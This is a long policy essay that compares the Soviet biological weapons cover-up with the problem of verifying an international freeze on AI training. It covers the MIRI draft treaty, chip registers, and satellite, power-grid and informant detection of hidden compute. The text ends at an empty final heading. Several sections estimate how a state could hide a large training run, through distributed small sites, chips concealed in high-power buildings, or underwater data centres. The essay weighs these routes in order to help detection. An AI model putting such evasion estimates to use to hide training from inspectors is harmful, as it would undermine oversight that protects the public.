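A top-secret order of 1971 called for the creation of Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian biotechnology agency. It had five main centres and about 40 other sites, while the armed forces and the agriculture ministry ran their own laboratories. According to *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010), Biopreparat's factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could have made tons of anthrax if Moscow had given the order. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes an attempt to combine bacteria with viruses so that an antibiotic that killed the bacteria would release the viruses.

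Few employees knew about the offensive work. The public story was that the institutes did civilian research, which did make up about 15 per cent of their work. Staff with some clearance were told that the rest was defensive. At Vector, the main virus institute, only about 30 of 4,200 employees had clearance for offensive work. The government classified the programme even more highly than its nuclear weapons, which, unlike the programme, were legal.

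The Soviet Union's gains are less clear. It stockpiled only older types of agent, and its genetically engineered ones weren't ready until around 1990. Leitenberg and Zilinskas couldn't establish whether the armed forces planned to use the weapons against the United States, China or Europe. The weapons also couldn't deter other countries, because the programme was secret.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

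Western governments might have discovered the truth in April 1979, when anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals with a military microbiology facility. The outbreak killed 68 people, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Early press reports described an explosion and a thousand or more deaths, which led American analysts to re-examine satellite images and intercepted messages from that spring, according to the National Security Archive.

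Satellites and intercepts couldn't show whether the facility still had an active weapons programme, and the analysts disagreed. The State Department's *Intelligence Assessment*, a secret document from about 1980 that the department's historians later published, records that most of the agencies involved saw a "high probability" that it did. The State Department thought the accident was evidence of weapons stocks, but not of continued production.

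The cause of the outbreak was disputed for 15 years. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), published in *Science*, mapped where the victims had lived and worked. Most had been in a narrow strip running south from the military facility, and livestock had died further along the same line. The wind had blown from the north shortly before the outbreak. The researchers concluded that anthrax had escaped from the facility into the air. They needed interviews with survivors and access to Russian health records, which they got only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

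### Two defectors and a cover-up

In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. He described a programme ten times larger than British and American intelligence had estimated, according to FAS.

Even then, the two governments took nearly seven months to protest. President George H. W. Bush met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Malta that December but didn't raise the subject. Germany's future and Gorbachev's weakening position were more pressing. Kremlin documents published by Hoffman show that Soviet officials were meanwhile arguing about how much to admit. The Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected that this would contradict every previous Soviet denial, and the ministry backed down.

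The American and British ambassadors finally protested, in private, on 14 May 1990. The next day the Politburo member who oversaw the arms industry gave Gorbachev a misleading account of the programme, so Gorbachev may not have known how much his officials were hiding. That week James Baker, the American secretary of state, handed the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, a summary of the evidence as they drove to see a monastery at Zagorsk, where the army had one of its biological weapons institutes. Shevardnadze replied that he didn't think it could be true, and his notes for their meeting in August read "We have no biological weapons."

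Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy director, later recalled taking the official reply to the Foreign Ministry, where a deputy minister said he knew none of it was true. Alibekov defected in 1992, changed his name to Ken Alibek and gave a much fuller account. The same year Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the convention and ordered the offensive programme to stop.

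### Inspections that stopped short of the army

British and American experts first visited Biopreparat in January 1991 and left more suspicious than they arrived. In September 1992, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open sites to one another, including Russian military sites. Hansard (1994), the record of the British Parliament, reports visits to five sites in Russia, all non-military. A later answer in Hansard puts the number at four.

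The experts never reached the military sites. Russian negotiators wanted to settle definitions and rules first, and demanded access to American military medical laboratories abroad. By 1996 Yeltsin no longer wanted to discuss the subject. The army's institutes were still closed to outsiders in 2016, according to Zilinskas, and Russian officials were again saying that the Soviet programme was purely defensive.

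Members of the convention meanwhile spent six years negotiating a protocol to verify compliance through inspections. The United States had complained most about Soviet secrecy, but it helped defeat the protocol by rejecting the draft in 2001. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, it did so partly because it didn't want outsiders examining its own biological programmes.

Dando and Whitby (2025) argue that two decades have been wasted because the convention is weak, and that it needs declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in December 2026 that the convention still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

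### Did Moscow think Washington was cheating?

Soviet officials had some reason to suspect the Americans, partly because of American deception. From about 1965 to 1971, American intelligence used double agents to feed Moscow false information about American biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement, the agents told Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever".

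Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the deception "a horrendous mistake" that "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax work, as quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). But there is little evidence that it caused the programme. None of the available Politburo documents mentions it, and none of the former Soviet scientists they interviewed had heard of it. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme had ended.

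Suspicion more clearly helped keep the programme going. KGB officers told weapons scientists that the Americans were doing the same work. Military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities to help generals win money for new weapons. Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the biological programme, had to persuade colleagues who thought nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. According to Zilinskas, Smirnov probably told them that Nixon had only moved the work to universities and private companies. They would have found this almost impossible to disprove.

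They could have pointed to a visit in August 1972, when Soviet officials toured former American weapons laboratories that were being turned over to cancer research. But the health minister, who led the group, complained that the visit was superficial, and one tour couldn't show that the work hadn't moved elsewhere. Regular inspections of many sites might have weakened Smirnov's argument, but the Soviet Union would then have had to admit American inspectors, who might have exposed its own secret programme.

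This was only partly a security dilemma. The United States had destroyed its weapons in front of reporters, but the Soviet Union built more. Ambitious scientists, a determined general and the chance of a one-sided advantage would probably have been enough to start the programme even without American deception. The lack of inspections made the programme easier to justify and much easier to hide.

### Why states refuse inspections

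Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states refuse arms control agreements because inspectors may learn too much. They find the usual explanation, fear of cheating, incomplete because a state can prove that it is keeping an agreement by letting inspectors in. Monitoring has to be thorough enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the other side would gain by attacking or building up its own forces. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, there is no agreement.

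A simplified version of their model shows how this can happen. Suppose a state that arms secretly has a 20 per cent chance of success, gains 60 if it succeeds and gives up 4 to make the attempt. Cheating then has an expected value of 8 (0.2 × 60 − 4). If exposed, the state loses the benefits of the agreement, worth 10, so the chance of exposure must be at least 80 per cent to deter it. In the model, a successful build-up always becomes known, so monitors have to catch three-quarters of the unsuccessful attempts (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8). If catching more than 60 per cent of them would require inspections that left the state open to attack, it couldn't safely accept enough inspection to reach three-quarters.

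In the model, an agreement would always be possible if inspections revealed only cheating, however great the temptation to cheat. Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking example of inspections that could reveal more than that. It had suspended its work on weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that had concealed the weapons ran his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and was helping his opponents. The United States took his resistance as a sign of guilt and invaded in 2003.

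The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention although neither could monitor the other well enough, which the theory doesn't easily explain. They could sign because the United States had already given up its biological weapons and the Soviet Union didn't intend to give up its own. The theory better explains why Washington later rejected inspections of its own biological programmes.

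### Missiles that could be counted

Nuclear missiles were easier to limit. Satellites could count the silos that held long-range missiles, so the United States and the Soviet Union could agree on limits in 1972 without inspectors. The missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 were smaller and travelled on mobile launchers, which could be hidden from satellites. At first, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time. Then American officials realised that this would let Soviet inspectors into the most secret American factories.

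Coe and Vaynman describe how negotiators got round this. The Americans proposed inspecting a single production plant, using a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles made there. Either side could still have hidden some missiles, but too few to make the other reject the treaty. The later START treaties limited long-range missiles and warheads and let inspectors check the numbers.

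New START, the last of these, expired in February 2026, even though missiles had not become harder to count. The United States and Russia then had no limit on their long-range nuclear arms for the first time in decades, according to Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026). Trump wants a new deal that includes China. China has less reason to accept limits because it has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen in November to discuss nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

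### Is AI more like missiles or germs?

| | Missiles | Biological weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian use of the same equipment | Little | Drug and vaccine production | Nearly all of it |
| Size of facilities | Large factories; some launchers are mobile | Small laboratories, but large factories for mass production | Very large data centres to train the best models; far smaller ones can run them |
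| Countable parts | Missiles and launchers | Almost none | Chips |
| Ease of copying | Each missile has to be built | A small sample can be grown into a large stock | Chips are very hard to make; models are easy to copy |
| What inspectors could learn | Weapon designs and the state of other forces | Drug companies' secrets and gaps in defences | Models, training methods, customers' data and where to attack |

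AI combines features of both. Chips can be counted, and few companies can make the best ones. But a finished model can be regrown from one hidden copy, like a germ. An agreement that limited chips could slow the training of new models, but it couldn't remove a dangerous model that somebody had already copied. It would also require an accurate count of chips, and smuggling already makes the number in China very uncertain.

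A data centre's size makes it easier to find but doesn't reveal what it is used for. Biopreparat also had large factories, and photographs of the buildings couldn't show what the staff were making. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the difficulty governments face in limiting a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. Biopreparat needed a cover story, whereas an AI company could train a forbidden model in a data centre that really did serve millions of customers.

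Inspectors would be the hardest part for either government to accept. An AI inspector who copied a model's weights would have the finished product, whereas a missile inspector who learns a design still needs a factory to build the missile. Inspectors would also learn how a data centre gets its power and cooling, which a saboteur would want to know. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore makes inspections harder to accept by encouraging rivals to prepare attacks on each other's data centres.

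Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at civilian sites than at military ones. That should help with AI, because companies own most AI data centres. But American companies also supply models for classified military networks, and China's more secretive government has more to hide from inspectors. The most promising precedent is the INF sensor. An equivalent for AI would report only whether chips were being used for forbidden training.

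An AI freeze would need a way to catch and answer violations quickly. The Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for 14 years when the Soviet scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected and exposed his country's secret programme. Britain and the United States then spent nearly seven months on other priorities before protesting, and they never restarted their own biological programmes because they didn't want the weapons. A government that caught its rival breaking an AI freeze would have a much stronger reason to restart its own work, so its threat to do so would be more believable. But if it took as long to protest, the rival could gain a longer lead than the United States now has over China.

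## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence and the search for hidden chips

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until scientists know how to build it safely. The researchers acknowledged that neither government was worried enough to sign. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the draft relies on inspection throughout, and it sets out in detail what each country would have to let the other see.

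### The terms of the draft

Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft treaty limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Below 10²² | Free of oversight |

A trillion trillion (10²⁴) operations is a small amount of training by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, took about three times as many. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous, and because training methods become more efficient each year. They would also ban using more than 10²³ operations to further train an existing model. Many existing models are open-weight, so nobody can recall them, but the treaty could stop people from improving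 them much.

Owners of any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move the chips to a declared site or declare their current site. They could keep the chips and continue running existing models on them. The threshold follows from the limit on training, because 16 H100s working at half their top speed would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. The treaty text gives governments 120 days to gather all these chips, but the timetable in an appendix allows two years for the smallest groups.

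The United States and China would start as the only members of an Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. A technical body would keep the register of chips and share everything it learned with both governments. Each government would also run its own checks with satellites, spies and analysts, so neither would have to trust that body. The members would promise not to interfere with one another's national technical means, a term from the missile treaties of the 1970s.

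A country that suspected a hidden site in another could ask for a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. These inspections are the weakest part of the draft because the council has to approve each one unanimously, so China could veto a visit to a Chinese site and the United States could veto a visit to an American one. A veto would look suspicious, but it wouldn't prove a violation. Iraq, for example, obstructed inspectors for years after suspending its weapons work. The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, close to the 18 a year that American and Russian inspectors carried out under their last nuclear treaty.

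People who reported violations would get anonymous channels, asylum for themselves and their families, and release from any confidentiality agreement. A defector revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme, so such reports could matter more than the formal inspections. Scher and colleagues also considered paying informants, but worried that governments would see this as bribing their citizens to defect.

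A country caught cheating would face sanctions first and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or air strikes on its data centres. The other members would agree in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression. This resembles MAIM, except that the treaty would define the red line and inspectors could help establish whether a country had crossed it. Before leaving the treaty, a country would have to destroy its AI chips or hand them over, but it is hard to imagine a nuclear power complying once it had decided to leave.

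### Watching, tracking and finding

Inspectors would have to monitor declared chips, track newly made ones, and find hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use this division in *How to Catch a GPU* to compare eight proposals for enforcing limits on AI. They think governments could already do the monitoring and tracking, but that the search for hidden chips would be the first of the three to fail as violations came to require less computing.

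At a declared site, inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras and measure how much power the chips used and how much data passed between them. They could also rerun a sample of the owner's reported work and compare the results. Training normally needs much faster connections between chips than answering customers' questions does, so one option is to fit cables that are too slow for training but fast enough for answering questions. That may not work for much longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research showing that large-scale training can now work with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. If inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the draft would require the owner to switch them off, which is crude but easy to check.

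The draft allows lighter inspection of sensitive sites, such as those of armed forces and intelligence agencies. Neither government would be likely to sign otherwise, because intrusive inspectors could learn so much. But these are also the sites where a rival would most expect to find a secret project.

New chips are easier to track because few factories can make them. Inspectors would record each chip at the factory and track it until it reached a declared site. If they couldn't monitor a factory, it would have to stop making AI chips. None of this helps with the very large number of chips already sold.

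### How small a data centre can satellites find?

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Their cooling equipment makes them recognisable. A 10-megawatt data centre could fit into about 2,000 square metres, but it would need rows of cooling towers, which other buildings of that size rarely have. A data centre with 1,000 H100s could use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

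The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single small study, in which a program searched satellite images for data centres. The program found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better than one researcher using public images, but nobody had tried to hide those buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might be able to conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one near the top of that range would be difficult.

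Investigators can also use sales records to look for hidden chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China without naming an owner, while the rest belong to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

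A chip's owner may be known even when its location isn't. The data centres that Epoch AI has located hold only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips, partly because it looked only for the biggest centres. Governments could locate many more chips by demanding records from the owners. The chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had taken to China by the end of 2025 would be harder to find, because their buyers already had a reason to leave no records.

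### What a large secret run would need

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, works out what it would take to train a model with 10²⁷ operations in secret within about two years. That is about 15 times the estimated figure for GPT-5. The calculation goes like this:

1. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations a second when it works with 8-bit numbers, the less precise kind that many developers now use for training.
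2. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Parshall assumes 40 per cent utilisation, which leaves about 792 trillion operations a second.
3. Over 740 days, or about 64 million seconds, one chip does roughly 5 × 10²² operations.
4. Dividing 10²⁷ by that figure gives about 19,800 chips.
5. Each chip uses about 1 kilowatt including its share of the server, and cooling adds 60 per cent, so the whole site draws about 32 megawatts.

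The arithmetic is correct, but it allows no time for breakdowns. With 16-bit numbers, the chips would run at half the speed, so the project would need almost 40,000 of them and 63 megawatts. With Nvidia's more efficient liquid-cooled chips, the 8-bit total would fall to about 19 megawatts, based on Parshall's figures. In each case, a single site would be large enough for satellites to find unless someone disguised it.

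The 740-day limit comes from an estimate of the longest training run worth starting under a treaty. At today's rate of progress, the longest worthwhile run is about four and a half months, because a project that started later with better chips and methods would overtake a longer one. A treaty that slowed progress would make longer runs worthwhile, which would give anyone cheating more time.

The chips and power needed for a training run fall in proportion to its size. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 2,000 H100s and 3.2 megawatts, which is the size of the largest data centre that the satellite study missed. A run of 10²⁴, the MIRI limit, needs only about 20 H100s. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training only above 10²⁷. Satellites could catch most violations of those bans, but the bans would permit much more capable models. MIRI's lower limit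 would be easier to break unnoticed, but it leaves a margin for error, because a model trained with slightly more than 10²⁴ operations would be about as capable as some that people already use.

### Splitting the training across many sites

A developer could also avoid having a large site. In ordinary training, thousands of chips work on one shared copy of the model and exchange results after every small batch of data, so they need to be in the same building. In the method that most worries supporters of chip limits, each site trains its own full copy on its own data for a while, then the sites share their changes, average them and continue training from the result. The developers of a model called INTELLECT-1 trained it this way over the internet, and its sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025).

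The method wastes computing power. The copies drift apart between exchanges, and their average is usually worse than a single shared copy would be. Each small site also has to fit the whole model into its memory, which keeps the model small, and beyond a certain point extra training does little for a small model.

Rahman (2026), who also works at MIRI, estimated in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* how large a training run someone could carry out using sites too small for the MIRI treaty to cover, connected by ordinary home broadband. Two sites with less than $2 million of hardware could exceed 10²⁴ operations within two years. Reaching 10²⁶ would take 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion, and the model would be only as good as one trained in a normal data centre with about a fifth as many operations.

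Parshall estimates that 124 to 298 sites would be enough for 10²⁶. The difference arises mainly because Parshall assumes each site has a connection ten times as fast and uses a modified version of Rahman's simulator. The lowest figure, 124, is a minimum because it assumes that splitting the training wastes nothing. Fewer sites would be harder for inspectors to find by chance.

Nobody has yet done this at close to that scale. The largest published run of this kind that Rahman found, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about half the MIRI limit and a two-hundredth of 10²⁶. Rahman calls the estimates above 10²⁶ very uncertain. But researchers at Google and elsewhere are improving the method for commercial reasons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if the method continues to scale up, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect large training runs by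 physical means.

Rahman doubts that governments could stop such a project by limiting internet speeds or monitoring traffic, and favours a register of chips, short-notice inspections and rewards for informants. The US Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would pay people who report illegal chip exports, and Rahman would extend the idea to secret training. Rahman also recommended counting the chips' memory as well as their speed, and the MIRI draft now does so. As a result, a cheat would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality.

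### Searching the electricity grid

According to Parshall, a site with 16 H100s uses about 26 kilowatts, roughly the same as 20 American households. Only about 16 per cent of American commercial buildings use more than that on average, and most of them use much less at night than during the day. AI training runs around the clock, so a small site with its own electricity meter would stand out.

Power companies have found similar loads before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing electricity at up to 4,000 sites, each using about as much power as 16 H100s. The power company compared the electricity entering each part of the network with what customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

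A careful cheat would hide the chips in a building that already used a lot of power. Parshall assumes that the building would need to use at least five times as much power as the chips, and estimates that about 235,000 American sites could hide 16 H100s this way. If 131 of those sites did, a visit to one chosen at random would have a 1 in 1,800 chance of finding hidden chips. About 5,300 visits over two years would then give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 131 sites, provided that inspectors always recognised the chips.

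| Operations in the secret run | Number of 16-chip sites | Random inspections a year | Inspections a year if very large buildings hide the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |

For comparison, the US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. By the same method, catching a run of just over 10²⁴ operations split between two sites would take about 91,000 inspections a year, so random searches could hardly enforce the MIRI limit itself. They would work much better against runs a hundred times larger, which need more sites and are therefore easier to catch.

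Inspectors might also find the first site only when training was nearly finished. But if they have a 95 per cent chance of finding a site within two years, they have about a 78 per cent chance of finding one in the first year.

All these figures describe the United States. Parshall used American data on buildings and power lines, assumed that nobody had tampered with the meter readings, and left out anyone who generated their own electricity off the grid. These assumptions are reasonable if the American government is looking for an American company that has broken the law, but poor if it suspects the Chinese government of running the secret project. China would have to hand over its own meter readings, and a government that was hiding a data centre could falsify them.

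The draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year also makes a random search abroad almost useless, so foreign inspectors would need to know where to look. If China had as many possible hiding places as the United States and used 131 of them, 40 random visits over two years would have about a 2 per cent chance of finding one.

Informants could tell them, and splitting a project across many sites creates more potential informants. People have to buy, install and repair the equipment, and Parshall estimates that each 16-chip site needs a technician about once a year. Rahman thinks rewards for informants would work well against private groups but poorly against a state, which can screen its staff and threaten their families. Still, a cover story like Biopreparat's wouldn't work. The draft would make any large undeclared group of AI chips illegal, whatever it was doing, so a witness would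 only need to recognise the chips.

A state that wanted to cheat would probably prefer one well-hidden site to hundreds of small ones, because it would waste less computing power and involve fewer people. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state might conceal a site with as many as 100,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about five months. That would be a serious violation, though the site would have less than a tenth of the capacity of Colossus 2. In a game-theory model, even a moderate chance of early detection can deter cheating, so the other side wouldn't need to be certain of finding the site.

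### Data centres under the sea

Such a site might be hidden on the seabed, where cold water would carry away the heat. Small underwater data centres already exist. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a steel capsule off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, and they failed about an eighth as often as servers on land. The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial underwater data centres off the island of Hainan.

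Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, asked whether a state could put 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater. Power and cooling would be manageable. Existing undersea cables carry far more electricity than the 150 to 200 megawatts required. Repairs would be the main problem. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, faults interrupted training about every three hours, and fixing them often means unplugging a part by hand. Nobody can do that inside a sealed capsule on the seabed, so a state would need many spare chips and connections.

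The capsules would be hard to find once they were in place. Their heat would probably show at the surface only in shallow, calm water, and underwater microphones would work only slightly better. But installing them would be conspicuous. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which requires skills similar to those needed to build the capsules, and the world has only about 60 cable-laying ships, whose positions are usually public. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheater would be more likely to build underground or inside an ordinary-looking factory. Construction is probably the best time to catch those projects too, although land-based builders are far more common than cable-laying ships.

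### What a count of chips can't show

Even a complete and accurate count of the world's chips would miss several things that governments care about.

One is progress in training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued during a freeze, a training run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve after three years what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today, and after six years what takes about 7 × 10²⁶. A single discovery can also bring years' worth of ordinary progress at once. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required to about a seventh.

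The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research into training outside monitored sites. To enforce this, officials would interview leading researchers and track where they worked. That may be possible for technical staff at the top AI companies, whom the authors estimate to number roughly 5,000. It would be much harder to detect a few people testing a new idea on ordinary computers. The research ban is also the part of the draft that scientists are most likely to oppose, and the authors say they are "not excited" about it.

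A chip count also can't show who has copied a model's weights, and a small hidden site could run a stolen copy for a team of hackers.

The third gap is that the MIRI draft would let both countries' armed forces keep using the AI they already had. Central Command could keep Maven, and intelligence agencies could keep searching for software flaws with models trained before the freeze. Inspectors might be able to tell whether chips were training a new model or running an old one, but finding out what the old one was doing is much harder. A freeze on training could therefore remove much of the fear of a decisive lead but leave the competition over everyday military AI largely unchanged.

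That gap grows as models improve. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models couldn't do much to advance AI research, so inspectors could concentrate on training. But AI now appears to be speeding up that research. If the models companies already have could invent better training methods on their own, a freeze would have to control what people asked them to do, which would mean reading the work of companies, scientists and government departments. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason to stop early.

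### Does AI suit arms control at all?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argue that the missile treaties' method of counting and capping weapons was never designed for this kind of technology. One AI model can draft a legal brief in the morning and write deceptive emails for hackers at noon, "with no inspectable change in inventory". They call the attempt to treat AI as a countable weapon a category error. (They also disclose that Claude 4.7 largely wrote the section containing this argument, from ideas that one of them had developed in conversation with it.)

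Dodge and Hochberg add that a treaty would hurt the United States more than China. American companies would obey it because courts would enforce it, but the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies didn't. China is also behind in models and chips, so it would gain from anything that slowed the United States down. Dodge and Hochberg would rather keep chips, chipmaking machines and cloud computing away from China, and build American AI as quickly as possible.

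The point about uses is right, and it would defeat a treaty that banned only military AI. It matters less for the MIRI draft, which limits training whatever the model is for. Training still needs specialised chips, which inspectors can count, and chip production is more concentrated than uranium deposits or missile workshops have ever been. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory.

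Dodge and Hochberg accept that these inputs are concentrated in Western and allied countries, and their own policy depends on that concentration. If Washington can track chips well enough to keep them from China, it should also be able to track them for a treaty. They correctly point out that current enforcement lets many chips through, but this is as much a problem for export controls as for a treaty. They cite estimates that the concentration will lose half its value in five to ten years, so neither export controls nor a treaty can rely on it indefinitely.

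Their suspicion of China is harder to answer. The United States and its allies can track chips from Taiwan without China's permission, but not chips that China makes for itself. The 10²⁷ run would need only about 2 per cent of the computing capacity that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce this year. Tracking Chinese-made chips would require foreign inspectors inside Chinese chip factories, which Beijing has given no sign of accepting. Huawei still depends on foreign memory, so for now the memory makers could report where they send it. That check will disappear once China can make enough memory of its own.

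## The agreements on AI between Trump and Xi in 2026

The 2026 agreements on AI between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping are far more modest than the MIRI draft. Over three summits, they agreed that their officials should discuss the risks and benefits of AI and warn each other about serious incidents. According to the American side, they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The agreements don't limit what either country may build or require either to admit inspectors.

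### The nuclear statement of 2024

US and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in May 2024, in Geneva. That November, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new talks began, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

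The Lima statement covers the decision to fire nuclear weapons but leaves out the systems that warn of an attack or track the enemy's submarines. If an AI wrongly reported a hundred incoming missiles and a president ordered retaliation, neither country would have broken the statement. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on red lines instead.

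Neither country can check that the other is keeping its word, but this matters less than it would for most promises, because a government that let a machine launch its missiles would endanger itself as well as its rival.

The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of US president. The delegations had also been badly matched, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests this was because China treated the talks as one way to steady the whole relationship, much like its earlier climate talks with the United States, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. A government that talks to improve relations may well stop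 when relations worsen, which is when the other side most needs the channel.

### Three summits and two sets of words

Trump visited Beijing in May. On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

Xi went to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The weekend before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his Chinese counterparts discussed AI alongside trade. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Both governments then published lists of what the summit had achieved, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

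The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, and its results are much less clear. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the presidents agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but gives no details. Bessent described the agreement on military decisions in a television interview the next day, which Reuters covered in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), published by AsiaOne. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither guardrails nor the armed forces.

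| Result | American wording | Chinese wording | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, agreed in May and set up in September | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" for "SI" | Written by both; each side can see whether the other turns up |
| Incident channel, September | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, with "AI" for "SI" | Written by both; neither can check that the other reports everything |
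| "Minimum guardrails", November | No published text; a news report without details | Xi urged coordination against the "safety risks" of AI | Only reported; nothing specific enough to check |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November | Bessent: no "major military operation" without a human being involved | Xi said AI should always remain "under human control" | Reported by one side; no means of checking |

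"SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's name for AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but "AI" still appears in the Chinese text published the next day and in the Chinese account of Xi's remarks in Shenzhen. The name itself matters little, but if the two governments can differ over what they agreed to call AI, Bessent's word alone is weak evidence of what Xi accepted about its use in war.

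At the September summit, the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces and communicating during them, according to the Chinese statement reported in *China and the US agree* (Wu, 2026). The memorandum isn't specifically about AI, but if a military AI system caused a dangerous encounter at sea, officers would probably need this military channel more than the one for AI incidents.

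### Did the November session take place?

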